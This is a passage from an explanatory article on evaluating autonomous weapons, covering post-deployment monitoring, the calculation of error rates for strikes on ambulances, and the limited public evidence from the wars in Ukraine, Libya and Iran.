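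The monitor would not detect an evacuation, because buses full of families look like any other buses. The enemy can also exploit it by burning tyres to make the scene look unfamiliar. Holding fire can also be dangerous, since a ship's gun that does so because of strange weather may let a missile hit the crew. The munition over the road can wait more safely, but it still needs a planned way to disarm itself and a clear place to come down when its fuel runs out.

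Some programmes may not have planned any monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). They had probably not seen a plan for it. The sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

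Once the munition has been used for a while, investigators can compare its results with the test report. They need an image from just before impact, which the munition has to transmit because the impact destroys its camera. If the enemy jams the link, another drone may have to photograph the wreck. Hospitals and relief organisations can report vehicles that never came back.

To calculate an error rate, investigators also need to know how many ambulances the munitions flew over without attacking. Suppose 3 of 200 strikes hit ambulances. If the munitions flew over 400 ambulances in all, they attacked 0.75 percent of them, which is consistent with the test result of under 1 percent. If they flew over only 30, they attacked 10 percent, and the commander should stop using them. The munitions should therefore send back images of vehicles they don't attack, and people should label at least a sample,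 because a log based on the recogniser's own labels would repeat its mistakes.

### What is known from current wars

Wars could supply the evidence that test ranges can't, but very little of it is public. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine. Pilots fly many of these drones by video link, so software didn't necessarily choose the targets. Amodei describes weapons in use in Ukraine as partially autonomous. In one common arrangement, the pilot picks a vehicle on the screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch, so that jamming the link won't stop the attack. A person has selected that target, so the drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition.

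The best-known report of autonomous attacks comes from an earlier war, in Libya. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts wrote that forces there had used weapons, such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, that were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that a drone had selected a particular victim by itself.

The U.S. military has confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the conflict with Iran and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Software that only advises on targets isn't an autonomous weapon, but outsiders can't tell from the statement how long a person spent on each decision or how often anyone rejected the software's advice.

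A video of a strike looks much the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and the same model of drone may be able to work either way. Armies and manufacturers choose which videos to publish, and they have little reason to release footage of a drone hitting an ambulance. Even a complete set of strike videos would leave out the vehicles that the drones passed over. The Pentagon must report to Congress every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, but this covers only one country. Inspectors who reach a burnt-out vehicle can often establish what it was, but to learn whether a person or a program selected it, they would usually need the log held by the army that launched the weapon.
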